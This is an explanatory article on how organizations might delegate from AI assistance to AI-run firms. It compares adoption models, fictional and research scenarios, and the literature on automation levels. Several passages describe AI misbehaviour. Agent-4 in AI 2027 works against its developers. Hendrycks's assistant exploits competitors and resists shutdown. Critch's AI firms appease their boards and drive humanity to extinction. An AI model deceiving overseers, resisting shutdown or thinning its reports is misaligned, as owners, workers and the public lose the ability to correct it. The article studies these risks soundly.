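# Stages of delegation from AI tools to AI-run organizations

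## What are the stages from AI tools to AI-run organizations?

An organization delegates to AI when it gives an AI system a task or decision that a person in the organization used to handle. The task may be as small as drafting a letter or as large as choosing which products to sell. Several writers expect organizations to delegate in stages, with AI first helping the staff, then doing their jobs, then the managers' jobs, then the executives', until people hold only titles or shares. Most of these accounts depend on AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

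### Who decides what in an organization

Companies tend to divide work into layers. Frontline staff produce the good or service, by hand or at a desk, and decide how to do their own tasks. Middle managers report to a higher manager or executive. They assign and check other people's work, settle disputes, and turn broad goals, such as reducing waste, into targets for a team. Executives choose the strategy and divide the money among departments. Above them, the board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as buying another company. The owners, usually shareholders, elect the board and share in the profits but rarely make decisions about daily operations.

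That arrangement sets out formal authority, which is the recognized right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and often someone else holds it, even when no AI is involved. A manager who signs every order that a trusted buyer puts on her desk has formal authority over purchasing, but the buyer has the real authority. The manager could refuse to sign, but she doesn't because she lacks the time and knowledge to do it sensibly.

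A hypothetical wholesaler sells supplies to restaurants and employs 200 people: 160 frontline staff, 32 middle managers and 8 executives. The average span of control (the number of people or agents one manager supervises) is therefore five for a middle manager and four for an executive. The purchasing department has ten buyers and two managers and reports to the head of operations, an executive who also oversees other departments.

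### The five stages

The five stages below condense several published accounts. No standards body has defined such stages, and the boundaries between them are a matter of judgment.

| Stage | Who acts | Who checks | Who sets goals | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Staff; AI drafts, searches and suggests | Staff, then their managers | Executives, and managers for their teams | Any member of staff, by ignoring the suggestion |
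| 2. Worker replacement | AI, in whole frontline jobs | Middle managers | Executives, and managers for their teams | Middle managers and anyone above them |
| 3. Manager replacement | AI, which also assigns and coordinates work | AI checks the work; executives check the results | Executives, who also set budgets | Executives and the board |
| 4. Executive replacement | AI, which also chooses strategy and allocates money | AI; people review its plans before approving them | AI proposes, people approve | Executives and the board, by refusing approval |
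| 5. Full AI operation | AI | AI | AI | Owners and title-holders, through their legal rights |

At stage 1, a buyer at the wholesaler asks an AI system how much cooking oil the customers will want next month. The system forecasts 400 cases, compares three suppliers' prices and drafts an order. The buyer knows that a hotel is about to close its kitchen for repairs, so she cuts the order to 300 and sends it. If the system broke down, she would do the same job more slowly.

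By stage 2 the ten buyers' jobs are gone. AI agents watch the stock, ask for quotes, haggle and place orders. The two purchasing managers tell the agents which suppliers to avoid and read a sample of the orders. One of them must approve any order above, say, $20,000 before the agents place it. The agents now learn about the hotel kitchen only if a manager hears of it and tells them.

Stage 3 removes the two managers. One agent divides the product lines among the others, checks their orders and reassigns work when a supplier fails. The head of operations gives this coordinating agent a yearly budget and a target, for instance that no more than 2% of customers' orders are not filled in full. She can still halt all purchasing with one instruction. But she sees individual purchase orders only if she looks for them, and she judges the agent by a monthly summary that it writes itself.

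At stage 4, the AI system sets the goals for purchasing. It draws up a plan to drop tableware, sign a three-year contract with one oil supplier and put the savings into a second warehouse. The head of operations and the board read the plan and either sign it or send it back, but they no longer draw up their own plan to compare it with.

At stage 5, no operating decision needs human approval. The AI system makes purchases, drops product lines and revises its own targets. The law may still require a named director, and the owners can sell or close the company. The term "AI-run organization" covers stages 4 and 5.

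If the whole wholesaler moved through the stages together, stage 2 would remove 160 of its 200 people and stage 3 only 32 more. Stage 3 may nevertheless reduce human control more, because after stage 2 each order still has a human manager close enough to question it, while after stage 3 eight executives oversee the whole company. Human direction becomes nominal when people keep formal authority but their decisions no longer change what the organization does. The table alone doesn't show when this happens, because a board that signs a stage 4 plan may have studied it closely or not at all.

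### What AI can do, may do, and must do

People can easily confuse what the AI system in that purchasing department can do with what the company permits it to do and what the company depends on it to do.

The system that drafted the oil order at stage 1 may have been able to send it, but the company had not given it permission. Suppliers of AI treat permission as a separate matter. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the September 2026 announcement of a line of always-on agents, has one heading for access and permissions and another for the review and approval of actions. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* advises IT departments to manage each agent as an entity with its own identity and permissions, much as they already manage people and applications. A company may also give an agent permission to negotiate contracts even though it does so badly, and may not discover the problem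 until the invoices arrive.

Dependence is harder to see because it can grow without anyone approving it. Suppose the wholesaler stays at stage 1 for ten years, with a human buyer sending every order. The experienced buyers retire, and their successors have never forecast demand without the system. Officially, the AI still only makes suggestions, but if it were switched off for a week, the shelves would start to empty. Some workers seem to be aware of the risk. In a Microsoft survey of 20,000 people who use AI at work, 43% of the most advanced users said they deliberately did some work without it to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of the rest. These figures are self-reported, and even so, most of the advanced users did not report doing this.

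The five stages describe who is allowed to act, set the goal, and stop the work. A company can move up the stages more safely as AI becomes more capable, but depending on AI makes it harder to move back down. The company may find out how hard only when it tries.

### OpenAI's five levels

One prominent ladder that ends in AI-run organizations measures capability instead. In July 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, showed its employees five levels for tracking its progress toward AI that outperforms people. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI*, executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together and considered them a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists them:

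1. Chatbots, which converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions (for several days at a stretch, in Gulf News' fuller account).
4. Innovators, which aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do "the work of an organization".

OpenAI placed its own systems at level 1, close to level 2. Its scale resembles the ones engineers use to grade self-driving cars. It happens to have five levels, the same as the number of stages above, but the levels do not correspond to those stages.

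Neither artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work better than people) nor superintelligence appears on the list. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where they belonged on it. One answer, which is also an objection to the scale, is that its top levels already describe superintelligence, even though the scale is meant for "human-level" AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many fields, including systems that do so by combining many lesser intelligences. A level 5 system that does the work of thousands of specialists at machine speed seems to qualify, and a level 4 system might too if it invents things that people could not have invented.

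How strong this point is depends on which organization OpenAI had in mind. Many taxi firms and grocery shops run without any brilliant employees, and an AI system could do all the desk work of the 200-person wholesaler without outthinking anyone. A system that did all of OpenAI's work would be very different, but the one-line definition covers both. The wholesaler example also casts doubt on the order of the levels. The company invents almost nothing, so AI could presumably run it (level 5) without being much of an inventor (level 4).

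The larger problem for delegation is that OpenAI's levels describe a system wherever it is installed, while the stages describe an arrangement inside one company. The wholesaler could rent a level 5 system and use it only to draft emails, which would leave the company at stage 1. By contrast, old-fashioned stock software has a small amount of real authority over purchasing, because it reorders napkins whenever the count drops below a set number and no human has to look at the order. Yet it would not reach level 1, because it cannot hold a conversation. Axios noted at the time that OpenAI's levels leave out AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. They also leave out who checks the work and who can stop it.

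OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept using the levels for at least six months. Newsio (2025) quotes him as saying in November 2024 that he preferred "these different levels" to the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. In January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that some people would call each of "our five levels" AGI. OpenAI is not known to have used the levels publicly in 2026, though this doesn't prove that the company has dropped them.

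In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then backed it as a shared measure for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures delegation even less directly than the five levels did. Pachocki conceded that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about, according to Mint's *Explained*.

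### Stages of adoption inside companies

Models written for companies that buy AI come closer. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes three phases on the way to what Microsoft calls the "Frontier Firm". First, AI helps people do the same work better and faster. Next, agents join teams and take on specific tasks at human direction. In the last phase, agents run entire business processes while people set their direction and check in as needed. In Microsoft's example, which is similar to the wholesaler, agents handle logistics from end to end while people guide them, resolve exceptions and manage relationships with suppliers.

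The first phase matches stage 1. The second falls between stages 1 and 2, since an agent that takes on a task has not taken over a job. The third is stage 2 with a varying amount of stage 3, depending on whether people or agents assign and check the work. Stages 4 and 5 have no counterpart, because the sequence ends with the third phase and Microsoft's guidance for customers describes the finished Frontier Firm as "AI-operated but human-led".

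Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) instead sorts work by what the human does, and names four patterns. An author produces the work and calls on AI for help. An editor corrects and approves AI's first draft. A director writes a specification and hands over whole tasks. An orchestrator designs a system in which many agents run in parallel and refer exceptions back to the human. Microsoft adds that the goal is not to move every task to the fourth pattern. *Architecting AI-Native Organizations* (Beutler, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI manager who works with the company's largest customers, offers a shorter sequence, "Ask-Assist-Automate".

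Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI to the companies they are advising here. An executive deciding whether to buy would probably dislike a diagram that ends with their own replacement. So the absence of stages 4 and 5 is weak evidence that delegation will stop at stage 3.

Microsoft says more openly that the progression is not strictly linear and that many organizations will be in all three phases at once. The wholesaler's purchasing could reach stage 3 while its loading bay stays at stage 1, because unloading a truck is physical work. Companies can also skip stages. One entrepreneur told Microsoft that a single AI tool let the business handle budgeting and forecasting without a chief financial officer, and a startup gave a junior marketer AI to run whole campaigns and never hired a marketing chief. These are anecdotes, and a person stayed in charge in at least the second case. Still, AI took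 on part of an executive's work there without first doing the work of middle managers, whom a very small company may not have. In their essay *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees who stress that the views are their own, likewise expect AI to enter the org chart at several points: "beneath, beside, and between us".

This makes it hard to tell a company's stage from the usual adoption figures. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, 46% of leaders said their companies were using agents to fully automate workflows or processes, but a workflow can be as simple as sorting invoices. Microsoft also reported in 2026 that the number of active agents in its office software had grown fifteenfold in a year. An agent counts as active if someone uses it on one day in 28, or if it completes one run by itself, so the growth shows how widely agents have spread but very little about what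 they are allowed to decide. Who reviews the agents' performance and who has the authority to change the workflows they run are better indicators of a company's stage, and Microsoft urges companies to settle both questions. At stage 2, the wholesaler's purchasing managers review the agents and can change the workflows. At stage 3, another agent does the reviewing, and the head of operations can change the workflow if she still understands it.

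## Which writers have described companies passing to AI control, and how do their accounts differ?

Microsoft's sequence for its customers ends with people in charge. Several novelists, bloggers and AI researchers have gone further and described companies that no human directs. None of them uses the five stages, so the stage numbers given here for their accounts are approximate. They disagree about whose job goes first, how long the change takes and whether it ends in disaster. They mostly agree that the change happens because companies that hold back from delegating lose business to companies that don't.

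### Accounts in which managers go first

In the earliest of these accounts, Marshall Brain's fictional *Manna* (2003), a fast-food chain called Burger-G installs a program, also called Manna, on a PC in the back of a restaurant. The program reads the cash registers and the time clock, works out what needs doing, and talks each employee through it over a headset, one small step at a time. It does both parts of a manager's job, assigning the work and checking it. After one employee cleans the restroom, for example, the program sends another to inspect it.

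Burger-G cuts more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year. It saves another $150 million through tighter staffing and harder-working employees, so most of the savings come from the workers who remain. Other chains have to install similar software to compete.

In Brain's next chapter, the software fires employees who arrive late and hires contractors. To get a parking lot repainted, it collects bids, checks references with other companies' copies of Manna, negotiates and pays a deposit, all in under ten seconds. Cheap computer vision does not arrive until about a decade after the first installation. Robots then take over the frontline work under the same software.

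Burger-G thus reaches stage 3 before stage 2. It does not reach stage 4, because the founder remains in charge and pays himself $100 million a year. The staff lose control instead, and no longer decide even which trash can to empty next. By the end of the book, the unemployed live in government dormitories, while a separate society in Australia shares out what its robots produce.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told a similar story about a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He called it the Production Web and wrote it in several versions. The management-first version goes like this:

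1. Technology companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions (stage 1).
2. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It replaces managers at various levels and sometimes chief executives (stage 3, in places stage 4). Companies that decline to use it fall behind.
3. Heavily automated companies in mining, building and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another.
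4. One of them develops an engineering version of the assistant, which can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the remaining workers (stage 5).
5. Goods become very cheap, and regulators lose track of how the companies make them. Board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
6. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

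The engineering-first version swaps the second and fourth steps but ends the same way. A coding assistant first replaces engineers, sometimes up to the chief technology officer, and a company later builds the version that manages. In another variant, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs. Critch also wrote a fast variant in which software agents have deals with almost every major company by day 150.

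He told the story several times to show how little the order matters. He compares a "robust agent-agnostic process" to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Such a process likewise survives interference with any one participant, and the participants can trade roles. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, so fixing or closing a single company would not stop it.

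The order would still matter a good deal to people inside these companies. If AI took over management first, human staff would be taking orders from software halfway through the transition. If it took over engineering first, human managers would still be directing the software at that point, and more people could notice a bad decision and reverse it.

### Accounts in which workers go first

Luke Drago's *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid* comes closest to following the five stages in order. His model covers only office-based companies with more than 500 employees, which would exclude the 200-person wholesaler. The first capable agents in his model can each do one junior employee's work at about human speed, but they make mistakes and need regular steering. In his example, an agent that does an analyst's job costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst.

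At this point the company can hire fewer graduates without firing anyone. As agents learn to work longer without help, it needs few junior staff and few junior managers. Then a recession or a bad quarter gives it a reason for layoffs. Later, agents do the office work better without senior managers, and only the top executives remain. Finally, some boards conclude that agents that can track everything the company does would also make better chief executives.

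Drago calls this last step his most speculative, since companies owned by agents may remain illegal for a very long time, perhaps forever. He also expects each department to have its own pyramid, with AI replacing software engineers sooner than salespeople, but he gives no dates. He has since marked the essay as out of date and replaced it with a longer series. Perhaps his most useful observation is that companies recruit juniors partly to find their future senior managers. A company that stops recruiting them saves money now, but fifteen years later it has nobody who learned the business from the bottom and could take the work back from AI.

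*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, takes place inside one fictional AI company, OpenBrain. AI first speeds up the company's programmers, then writes the code while engineers manage teams of AI agents. By the middle of 2027 most of the human researchers can't usefully contribute, though the best still have better judgment about which experiments to run. By the autumn an AI system called Agent-4 does the research and the staff struggle to follow it. After evidence emerges that Agent-4 is working against them, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they do, and AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other they shut it down, build AI systems that they can monitor more easily, and keep control in the hands of a very small group. The pace depends on OpenBrain's product being AI, because each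 improvement helps the company build better AI, which wouldn't happen at a restaurant chain.

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, imagines how mass layoffs would affect the rest of the economy. The firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and labeled it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies lay off office workers from early 2026 and their profits rise. Businesses threatened by AI, such as software sellers, adopt it fastest because they have little choice. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, saving $15 million overall. But laid-off workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the stock market is 38% below its peak.

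The companies in Citrini's account have reached stage 2 and perhaps parts of stage 3. Humans still coordinate "at the highest level", so they control each company but have lost control of what the companies do together. Critch describes the same loss of collective control, but in Citrini's account the resulting harm is a recession.

### Accounts that begin with the chief executive

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023) for Time magazine. It begins with a chief executive whose new AI assistant drafts emails and suggests purchases (stage 1). The assistant becomes better at this than the employees, so the chief executive gives it the whole inbox and then access to the bank accounts (stage 2). After months without an error, its work is checked less often. The chief executive starts assigning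 it open-ended goals, such as designing the next product or exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computers. Companies that delegate less fall behind, which encourages more delegation. Eventually the chief executive's role is "largely nominal" (stage 4, on the way to stage 5).

Middle managers barely appear in this account. The chief executive delegates directly, so the people who might have objected to an odd purchase are no longer involved. The account also depends on a fallible inference from email to larger projects. Months without an error in the inbox are decent evidence that the system can handle email, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a marketing campaign or a product launch, where a mistake may take a year to show.

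In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel skips the transition to AI control and assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. The essay was out by January 2025, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted it. Patel argues that most people think about how clever a single AI system will be and overlook that a company can copy it.

Patel uses Google as his example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees himself and has to rely on filtered reports. Google could run as many copies of an AI version of him as it has chips for. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb what the copies learned, and Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for it. Stages 3 and 4 would then arrive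 together, because the new middle managers would be copies of the new chief executive.

Patel says this would remove the principal-agent problem inside the company, which arises when people acting on someone else's behalf have their own goals. That holds only if the original AI system shares the company's goals. If it doesn't, every copy has the same fault, and no independent-minded manager is left to catch it. In a footnote, Patel concedes that the problem gets worse between the company and its shareholders, who will still know "roughly nothing" while the AI running the company knows nearly everything.

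### Companies without human owners or customers

People still own the company in Stage 5. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, went further in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders want to retire. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice.

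The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that tries out many designs and keeps the best. It then replaces the workers with robots (stage 2) and the chief executive with an algorithm that runs the business (stage 4, or stage 5 if nobody has to approve its plans). Each change raises profits. Then an investment fund run by software buys the shares, and the company's batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Once this has happened everywhere, the economy grows rapidly but benefits nobody.

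Alexander then argues against himself. Two companies could in principle sustain each other without people, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine more steel. But no human customer would pay for such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. Humans also funded the first company, so tracing the ownership back far enough should lead to a person. He still worries that if a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no human wants. He didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would transform the world before such an economy could develop.

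*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can fill those roles more cheaply, people lose bargaining power, and losses in one area spread to others. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that collects most of its taxes from those companies has less reason to refuse. In this account, the drift doesn't depend on accidents or on an AI system plotting against anyone. The wholesaler is a small example, since its owners could remain in full control of it while the 200 former employees lost their income and much of their political influence.

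### The accounts side by side

| Account | First to go | What drives each step | When people lose control | Stated timescale | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Restaurant managers | Savings, then pressure from rivals | Staff lose it at once; executives keep it | About a decade from software managers to robot staff | Dormitories for the jobless; shared wealth in Australia |
| Alexander | The inventor, then workers | Profit | When software also owns the companies and buys their goods | Tolerable for "the first couple of years"; no date | Growth that serves nobody |
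| Critch, management first | Managers | Competitive pressure to produce | When people depend on the companies too much to stop them | "A few years" to replace most workers; no overall date | Extinction |
| Critch, engineering first | Engineers | Competitive pressure to produce | As in the management-first version | As in the management-first version | Extinction |
| Hendrycks | Employees who handle the executive's routine tasks | A clean record, efficiency, rivals | As the chief executive's role becomes nominal | None | AI corporations run the economy |
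| Kulveit and co-authors | No fixed order | Competition in business, politics and culture | Gradually, as institutions stop needing people | None | Lasting loss of influence, possibly extinction |
| *AI 2027* | Programmers | A race between companies and between countries | Late 2027, in one of two endings | About three years | Extinction, or control by a small group |
| Drago | Junior office staff | Cheaper agents, rivals, shareholders | When boards replace the top executives | None | Some companies run wholly by AI; falling wages |
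| Patel | Everyone; the story starts afterward | Copying and market selection | Unclear; shareholders know too little to judge | None | Much larger firms, still subject to profit and loss |
| Citrini Research | Office workers | Layoffs that pay for more AI | Not within the company | Early 2026 to June 2028 | Mass unemployment and a market crash |

Competition appears in nearly every row of the table, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because these writers read one another and several rows may repeat the same persuasive idea. Critch lists Alexander's post among the work that came before his own, and Alexander helped write *AI 2027*.

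A scenario can show that the steps fit together. In most of these stories, each decision is a routine one that a sensible manager might make, and nobody votes to hand the company to AI. They show how such a change could happen without a villain or a rebellious machine. Writing a scenario out can also expose a weak step, as happened when Alexander tried to remove the human customers.

A scenario can't show how likely its ending is. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely, because all the details have to come true. If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 26% chance. Patel said he was "25% sure" that his essay was even roughly right.

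A scenario's influence is also weak evidence of its accuracy. Citrini's memo spread so widely that that week's market dip may have been the first partly caused by self-published fiction, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities soon rebutted the memo, blaming the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

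An older text of *Manna* gave dates that readers can check. That text, which a blog quoted in Robotic Nation's *Straight out of Manna* (2006), had rival chains installing the software by 2012 and nearly every American business with many minimum-wage workers following by about 2014. A review by Mr. Roboto (2008), also titled *Manna*, puts the first installation in May 2010. No such wave of installations came. The text now on Brain's website replaces the years with "soon". The missed dates don't show that the mechanism is wrong, but a version without dates is much harder to disprove.

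### Would companies with loyal AI still serve their shareholders?

In the Production Web, Critch describes companies whose objective is, loosely, "maximizing production". Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its owner wants), thought the account lacked a central explanation. He asked why any company would have that objective if its AI were aligned with its shareholders.

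An aligned company would also automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as they did. But its shareholders would receive the proceeds and could spend them on whatever they liked, including food and clean water. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would have explained to the board where things were heading. Christiano concluded that the story describes AI that doesn't do what its owners want, in which case ordinary alignment research is the best remedy.

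Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. Each board gives up a little of it for speed, for example by dropping its regular check-ins with the AI chief executive, because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would like all of them to slow down, but one that did so alone would fall behind, and antitrust law may prevent an agreement. Companies find it easy to make deals about simple things like production but hard to make deals about keeping humans safe, so the simple things take priority. Critch thinks the failure is in the bargaining between companies, and that making the AI system inside each company more obedient would not fix it.

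Christiano disagreed. He considered a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. He also thought the competitive pressure was too weak to support Critch's argument. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, spending the rest on a decent life, your share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time it has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. He added that taxes usually transfer far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

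Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he expected ruthless companies to get ahead early. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, answered that a handful of major powers could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die. Critch nevertheless saw at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from two or more cultures gradually loosening their control of AI.

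Christiano's argument about shareholders seems stronger than Critch's. Critch describes boards that can't tell whether their companies serve them, and it is hard to see how that could happen if the AI running those companies were honest with them. But Christiano is defending a company that looks after its owners. A buyer whom the wholesaler laid off at stage 2, and who holds no shares, gets nothing from an AI system that serves the shareholders perfectly, so she has to rely on the taxes. Kulveit and his co-authors would ask how long a government that no longer needs her work will keep paying her.

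### Does competition favor selfish AI?

Hendrycks supports his story about the chief executive with an argument from evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits, and spread more if they are fitter. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers copy and adjust the systems that do well and discontinue the rest, and they can do this faster than fruit flies breed. His example is the software that recommends videos and posts. Platforms kept the versions that hooked users, and platforms that refused lost out.

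He therefore expects AI systems that are hard to control and "selfish", meaning that they gain influence at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He also expects them to resist being switched off, because companies will come to rely on the systems they are least likely to turn off.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that this sort of selection looks more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people bred dogs from them, often choosing the docile ones. Companies likewise choose AI systems for a purpose, and buyers will usually prefer systems that obey. So even a fiercely competitive market needn't produce selfish AI, because it rewards whatever customers want.

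The recommendation software fits their account fairly well. It stayed under its owners' control and held people's attention, as the platforms wanted, but it harmed users. Breeders can also choose badly, as they did with pugs, many of which have trouble breathing. In the same way, a company may select for quick results while believing that it is selecting for obedience.

The objection weakens Hendrycks's claims about selfishness more than his story about the chief executive. That story requires only a useful assistant, a run of good results and some competitors. Even an entirely docile AI system could leave the chief executive just as idle, since she would stop checking a system that had never given her any trouble.

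Boudry and Friederich do think natural selection could make AI systems a grave threat, but only if the systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. At stages 1 to 3, people still choose which AI systems the company uses. A stage 5 company would choose its own, and if its suppliers and rivals did the same, people would no longer be selecting the systems.

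## What do engineers' scales of automation say about delegation inside an organization?

Those scenarios are about companies that don't exist yet. For about half a century, engineers and psychologists have studied a narrower, testable question: what happens to a person who hands part of a task to a machine and then has to supervise it? They want to understand the work of people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant operators, although many of their experiments have tested students instead. They compare machines by level of automation, a position on a scale that describes how a task is divided between person and machine.

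### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The best-known scale began underwater. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people can control undersea vehicles and their robot arms from a distance. In one system at their MIT laboratory, an operator could program an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gave the nut half a turn, tugged at it, and turned it again if it still resisted. The operator could press a stop button or take over the controls at any moment. In paraphrase, their ten levels for splitting a job between person and computer are:

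1. The person does the whole job, and the computer at most carries out the finished instructions.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. The computer lists the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer picks an action and does it if the person approves.
6. The computer picks an action and tells the person early enough to stop it.
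7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The wholesaler's purchasing fits this list fairly well. At stage 1, when the buyer cuts the AI system's order from 400 cases of oil to 300, the system is at level 3 or 4. At stage 2, orders above $20,000 are at level 5, because a manager has to approve them. Smaller orders are at level 7 if the agents report every one. At stage 3, the head of operations sees an order only if she looks for it, which is level 8. The coordinating agent also decides what goes into her monthly summary, and that is close to level 9.

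The computer does the same work at levels 7 through 9, and only what the person finds out changes. So a company can lose control of purchasing without giving the AI system any new tasks, if it lets the system report less.

Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the list.

### Four functions instead of one

A single number also can't show which parts of the work are automated. A system that reads every sensor in a power plant but never operates a valve is highly automated in gathering information but does not automate action at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. *What to Automate* (2013)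 defines the type of automation as the function that the machine supports, and the level as how much of the control the machine has.

They wanted designers to choose the levels mainly by their effect on the person's performance, and then by how reliable the machine is and what a bad decision would cost. Their grid for the wholesaler's oil orders might look like this:

| Function | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
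|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Medium: AI collects prices and past sales; the buyer hears about the hotel kitchen | High: managers pass on news if they hear it | Full | Full |
| Analyzing it | Medium: AI forecasts demand; the buyer corrects the forecast | High: managers read a sample of orders | Full | Full |
| Choosing an action | Medium: AI drafts the order; the buyer changes it | High: a manager must approve orders above $20,000 | Full, within a budget | Full, within a budget |
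| Carrying it out | None: the buyer sends the order | Full | Full | Full |

Most of the change in the grid comes between stages 1 and 2. Stage 3 adds less, with an agent taking over the checking that two managers used to do, and nothing changes between stages 3 and 4. The grid therefore misses the AI system's plan at stage 4 to drop tableware and tie the company to one oil supplier for three years. Showing that would require a second grid for the task of setting purchasing goals. In that grid, choosing an action would go from manual to highly automated in one step, because the AI system writes the plan and people only sign it.

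### What happens to the people who supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge found a flaw in a common reason for automating. Designers give a job to a computer because they think it does the job better than the operator. They then ask the same operator to check that the computer does it properly, and to handle whatever they couldn't work out how to automate.

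That leaves the operator with monitoring and emergencies. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also get worse at handling emergencies, because their skills fade without practice and they have to step in just when something unusual is happening. She added that the automated plants of her day still relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same kind of work, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

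Suppose the wholesaler's oil supplier starts delivering late at stage 2. A manager might miss the problem because she has stopped opening the reports, which have been fine for months. Researchers call this complacency, and it is what happens to the chief executive in Hendrycks's story. Or she might open the report but be unable to tell why the agents keep using that supplier, which would be a loss of awareness. Or she might understand the problem but not know whom to phone because she hasn't negotiated with a supplier in six years, which would be a loss of skill. She has to avoid all three to be a useful check.

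Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see how such effects change as automation increases. They counted a system as more automated if it took on later functions in the four-part grid, or more of any one function. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. But people knew less about what was going on, and they did worse when the automation failed. Johnson (2025) still cites the result as a clear trade-off.

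The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. The wholesaler makes that move at stage 1, when the AI system starts drafting orders instead of only forecasting demand. If the result carries over to office work, the buyer could start to lose her understanding of her job while she is still officially making every decision.

One proposed remedy is to use an intermediate level of automation that keeps the person involved in the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which the engineer David Kaber co-wrote, tested such levels. The wholesaler could do something similar by having its managers place a tenth of the orders by hand. This would cost money every month but would help only when something broke.

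Supervising AI agents may be harder than watching a gauge, because the supervisor may not know what the agent can do. In their survey *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe research in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions at all, because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

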